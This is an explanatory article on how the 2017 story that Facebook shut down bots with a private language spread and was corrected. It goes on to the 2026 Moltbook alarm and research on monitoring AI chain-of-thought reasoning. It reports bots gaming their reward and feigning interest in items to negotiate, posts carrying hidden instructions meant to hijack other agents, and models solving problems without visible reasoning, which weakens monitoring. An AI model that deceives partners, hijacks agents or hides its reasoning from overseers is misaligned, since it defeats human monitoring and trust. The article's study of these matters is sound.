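Fast Company supplied much of the material for the shutdown story. Digital Journal, IGN, IFLScience, PC Gamer, The Mary Sue, IBTimes UK and Global News all cite it. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* follows Wilson's article almost sentence by sentence in places, including the line about a mistake in programming. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) even attributes the claim that Facebook shut down the AI to "a report by Fast Co Design".

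Wilson's version of Bob's line has a doubled "can", probably a typing error, that also appears in IFLScience, SiliconANGLE, BGR, HotHardware, Scroll.in and The Santiago Times. That suggests they all got the line from his text, though some may have got it through another site. Sites that printed a single "can" may also have used Fast Company, since Digital Journal printed the line that way and named Fast Company as its source.

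The timing is also evidence against the magazine. The Atlantic's two reports in June were at least as excited in tone as Wilson's, and they led to articles about poetry and linguistics. The shutdown reports with known dates all appeared after Fast Company had put "Should We Stop It?" above "Then they stopped it." Someone who read only those two lines could have concluded in good faith that Facebook had switched something off because it was dangerous.

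Wilson's article quoted Lewis giving the true reason and did not report that anyone was afraid. Snopes found no fear-mongering in it. Gizmodo compared what followed to a game of "content telephone" that ended in "thinly veiled doomsaying". Quartz named BGR and Digital Journal as examples of misleading coverage.

When BOOM asked Wilson about the shutdown, he answered, "My understanding is that it was reprogrammed to speak in English." He thought the researchers had probably shut the program down for a moment to do this, and added that "here's a point where literalism is difficult". It is difficult because changing a training set-up normally means ending one run and starting another.

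Fast Company's presentation was ambiguous and needlessly dramatic, but other outlets introduced the falsehood. Digital Journal added the fear of losing control, PC Gamer wrote that the researchers were spooked, and BGR wrote that they panicked. They could have avoided the mistake by reading the article that Digital Journal and PC Gamer both cited. SiliconANGLE also wrote about pulling the plug, but it explained that Facebook wanted an AI that could negotiate with people.

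Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed both journalists and corporate laboratories. In a 2018 Guardian essay by Oscar Schwartz, excerpted in the blog post *The unhinged discourse around AI*, he described watching the story go from "interesting-ish research" to "sensationalized crap". He blamed opportunistic journalism that misrepresents research to get clicks, a description that fits Fast Company's headline as well as BGR's. In 2017 he had told The Register that some of the responsibility lay with corporate laboratories, which aggressively promoted their results in posts with "the look and feel of journalism". Facebook's June announcement is a fair example, since it claimed that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". The company then did little to correct the shutdown story. BOOM noted that it had issued no statement, although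 Batra objected publicly on July 31.

In a column, The Hindu's readers' editor focused on the agency report and the failure to check it. Metroplus printed the report, but the editors of the paper's main section rejected it. They had asked who the primary source was, which experts the agency had interviewed and what the technical development was, and found that the agency was relaying another website's report. Within twelve hours, technology reporters were publishing corrections. The column wrongly credits Gizmodo's Tom McKay with interviewing the Facebook researchers; McKay had taken their explanations from Wilson's article in Fast Company.

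## How did the researchers respond, and did the correction last?

Dhruv Batra responded to the shutdown story in a Facebook post on July 31, 2017, and Mike Lewis gave Snopes a fuller account. Both denied that anyone had shut down an AI. Several outlets then corrected the story, but some introduced new mistakes, and the original claim kept circulating for years. In 2026 Batra saw the same pattern in the alarm over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

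### Batra's post

Batra wrote that he came back from CVPR, a computer vision conference, to find his feeds full of articles "describing apocalyptic doomsday". The Logical Indian reproduced this opening of his post with its date, a Monday. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), an item from the news agency IANS, has the longest quotations from the post but dates it to Tuesday evening.

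He told readers that bots inventing their own language might sound alarming to outsiders but was "a well-established sub-field of AI, with publications dating back decades". That description fits experiments in which bots build a code from scratch better than it fits the accidental drift at Facebook.

Batra explained the drift by saying that programs trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". The repeated "to me" may be one example, and the finished bots' habit of repeating a demand, in good English, until their partner gave in may be another. This is a sound reason not to suspect the bots of secrecy, but it isn't entirely comforting, because a program that raises its score in a way its makers did not expect can also do something they did not want.

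He objected mainly to the word "shutdown". He wrote that analysing the reward and changing an experiment's parameters was not the same as "unplugging" or "shutting down AI". If it were, he argued, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine". A job is a single run of a program, and researchers often end runs early.

He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" but declined to link to particular articles or answer them individually, "for fear of continuing this cycle of quotes taken out of context". BOOM emailed him further questions and got no reply. Georgia Tech, where he was an associate professor, drew attention to the post on August 3 in a short notice, *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

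IANS, which had helped spread the shutdown story in India, changed little in its coverage after the correction. It reported Batra's criticism of "media" without mentioning its own part. The item's first sentence still referred to Facebook "shutting down one of its AI systems", and later sentences repeated that "things got out of hand" and that the bots had created their language without human input. A reader could finish the item believing that the shutdown had happened and that a researcher was annoyed about the tone of the reports.

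### What stopped and what continued

Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He accepted that the bots in some early experiments had a simple language "in some sense", but said this was "not important or particularly surprising". Because the team wanted bots that could communicate with people, he said, "we stopped those experiments" and used additional techniques to keep the English normal.

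One passage of Lewis's statement matches Batra's post almost word for word, except that Lewis wrote "stop a job" where Batra wrote "kill a job". Evidently one of them borrowed the wording or they agreed on it, so the two statements aren't independent confirmation. The team's publications from before and after the panic are better evidence.

Lewis's account depends on the difference between ending a training run and ending a project. A researcher who stops a run that is producing "to me to me to me", changes the settings and starts again is still working on the same project. It is therefore fair to say that Facebook stopped an experiment, and The Independent's amended wording, that Facebook "abandoned an experiment", is close to that. The claim that Facebook shut down its AI is false, because the team went on training the same kind of bot for the same purpose.

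Lewis and colleagues had already written in their June paper that they wanted to make the bots' messages more varied "without diverging from human language" and to try other negotiation tasks. Two of them, Yarats and Lewis, were still at Facebook AI Research that December, when they returned to the game of books, hats and balls. Their paper, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), described a new way to stop the drift from human language.

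They also wrote that bots can drift because, in self-play, a bot can earn a high reward by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that the original model never saw in training. A garbled message can therefore earn a reward because the partner handles unfamiliar input badly, even if the message means nothing to either bot.

They solved this by separating the choice of a proposal from the choice of words. For each pool of items, the program learned to sort messages into 50 groups by their effect on the rest of the conversation. When the pool was two books, a hat and two balls, for example, one group contained both "i would like the hat and 1 book" and a message that refused to give up the hat but offered the other side a book and two balls. The two messages propose the same deal in very different words.

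Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the part of the program that picked a group. The part that turned the group into a sentence had been trained on human dialogues and was left unchanged, so training for points could no longer damage the English. Only 1% of the resulting dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for a version of the earlier method. In tests, people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. The new model scored 3.60 after reinforcement learning, the older type of model 3.52, and human players 3.85. The improvement in rated language was small, but the new model also won more points.

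Facebook also kept studying invented codes. In November 2018 it published *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things*, about pairs of agents that exchanged symbols about images. The agents succeeded by matching low-level features of the pictures, without recognising whether an image showed a cat or a couch. If Facebook had panicked over a private bot language in 2017, it would have been unlikely to set up more of them and publicise the results sixteen months later.

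### Corrections that disagreed with each other

Corrections began to appear around August 1. The outlets that published them agreed that nobody at Facebook had panicked, but disagreed about whether anything had been shut down. Gizmodo wrote that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation". The Register wrote that "no AI was shut down or killed", and BOOM wrote that the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots. The Logical Indian wrote that Facebook "did shut down the project", and a few lines later quoted Batra rejecting that description.

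The accounts in Gizmodo and The Register are compatible, because ending some conversations doesn't mean ending the program that produced them. The Logical Indian's account contradicts Lewis and the later papers.

Some writers rejected the claim that the AI was too clever but said it was too stupid instead. The Logical Indian concluded that Facebook had shut the AI down "because it was too dumb", and Quartz used the same phrase in its headline. In WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), the radio host Gregg Stebben said the bots had failed at their task of negotiating. But a Facebook spokesperson had told The Atlantic in June that such conversations sometimes still ended in deals. The bots' failing was instead that they were unsuitable for talking to people, which the researchers had not yet trained them to avoid.

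Quartz also wrote that Facebook stopped work on the prototype and "built another, smarter bot" that used English. This makes a change in training sound like a replacement of the bot. The Register was also wrong to describe a "software bug", since the code worked as written.

The corrections differed most over what the garbled messages were. The Register said the bots were "hardly speaking in a language, let alone developing one", and quoted Zachary Lipton calling such programs "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Gizmodo called the exchange a shorthand that was understandable once someone explained it. Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", although Facebook's game had no oranges. Nobody had published a translation, so Gizmodo and Quartz both claimed more than the evidence supported.

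The BBC was more careful. Its reporter Chris Baraniuk wrote that the networks were probably modifying human language to interact more successfully, and that "whether their approach worked or not was another matter". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) quotes the passage. Baraniuk was right to leave open whether the new phrases helped, but he described the networks as "simply trying" to change the language, which suggests a purpose they didn't have.

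### From 2017 to Moltbook

The shutdown story kept circulating after the corrections. It soon appeared in academic writing as an example of how people tell stories about machines. *If software is narrative*, an article about the early chatbot ELIZA, opens with the reports that Facebook's researchers "were forced to terminate an experiment". USA Today was still fact-checking the claim in 2021.

In early 2026, people became similarly alarmed about Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents can post and humans can only watch. Some agents appeared to be discussing encrypted channels that humans couldn't read. One technology site reported that an AI was calling on others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans", and Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity".

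Batra, by then a co-founder of the AI agent company Yutori, told Kahn of Fortune that it felt like "that same movie" playing again. He thought people wanted to find intentions in behaviour that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". He said the agents' training data had doubtless included coverage of his own 2017 experiment, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, the false story may have helped produce text that looked like evidence for it, because a model trained on stories about bots with secret languages is more likely to write about them.

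Kahn said the technical causes were nevertheless different. Facebook's bots drifted during reinforcement learning, when the results of each conversation changed how they produced the next one. The agents on Moltbook ran on large language models that had finished training, so nothing they posted changed the underlying model. These models had learned mostly from human writing, which includes many forum posts asking to continue in private messages and plenty of science fiction about rebellious machines. Such a model is likely to ask for a private channel on a site for bots, whether or not the channel would help it do anything.

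It was also unclear how much of the material came from agents acting alone. A researcher who examined the three most widely shared screenshots traced two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist. Once one agent had posted about consciousness or secrecy, other agents read the post and wrote similar replies.

Moltbook was still unsafe, and the talk of secret languages drew attention away from risks that people could already measure. Many of its agents could use software on their owners' computers, and one analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents. The security firm Wiz found an open database with 1.5 million API keys, the codes that give programs access to online services. Batra called the agent software "a security nightmare" and said he wouldn't put it on any personal device.

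### Is it dangerous if people can't follow?

Wilson had asked in his headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages humans can't understand. Snopes asked Lewis whether he saw anything inherently dangerous in it, and he said no. He acknowledged that AI systems often solve problems in ways people find hard to interpret, but said they were "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people".

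This answers the fear that bots might use a private language to pursue their own aims. It is less convincing about bots that pursue a badly chosen goal, or a well-chosen goal by bad means. Facebook's negotiating bots feigned interest in an item when doing so served their goal, and researchers would have had much more trouble noticing this if the bots' language had drifted from English.

In his 2026 article, Kahn is more worried about the future. He warns that agents that learn continuously through reinforcement learning and have to cooperate with similar agents could develop private ways of communicating that people "might struggle to decipher and monitor". He presents the subject as one Batra raised but doesn't quote him on it, so it is unclear how much of the warning is Batra's. The warning is reasonable either way, because it describes far more capable systems under the conditions of Facebook's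 early runs.

Being able to read what AI systems write matters more now than in 2017, because developers use that text to check on the systems. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can search it for signs of bad intent.

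That reasoning can also become harder to read during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and then trained it to use language consistently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, lists language consistency among the rewards. Batra had said his bots lacked this kind of incentive.

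R1-Zero's behavior only partly resembles that of the 2017 bots. It was a single model writing out its own working, so it had no partner to develop a code with, and a bilingual reader can follow the words in its mix of English and Chinese. The case does suggest that reinforcement learning plays a bigger part in some language models than Kahn implied when he wrote that they get "only a tiny bit" of it.

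A newer problem is reasoning that never appears in writing. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

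One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

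This differs from the 2017 case because there is no strange language to translate. The newer models are becoming harder to follow as they get better at modelling human language, whereas Facebook's bots had moved away from it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a base model gets better at reasoning without writing it out as its perplexity falls, meaning as it gets better at predicting text.
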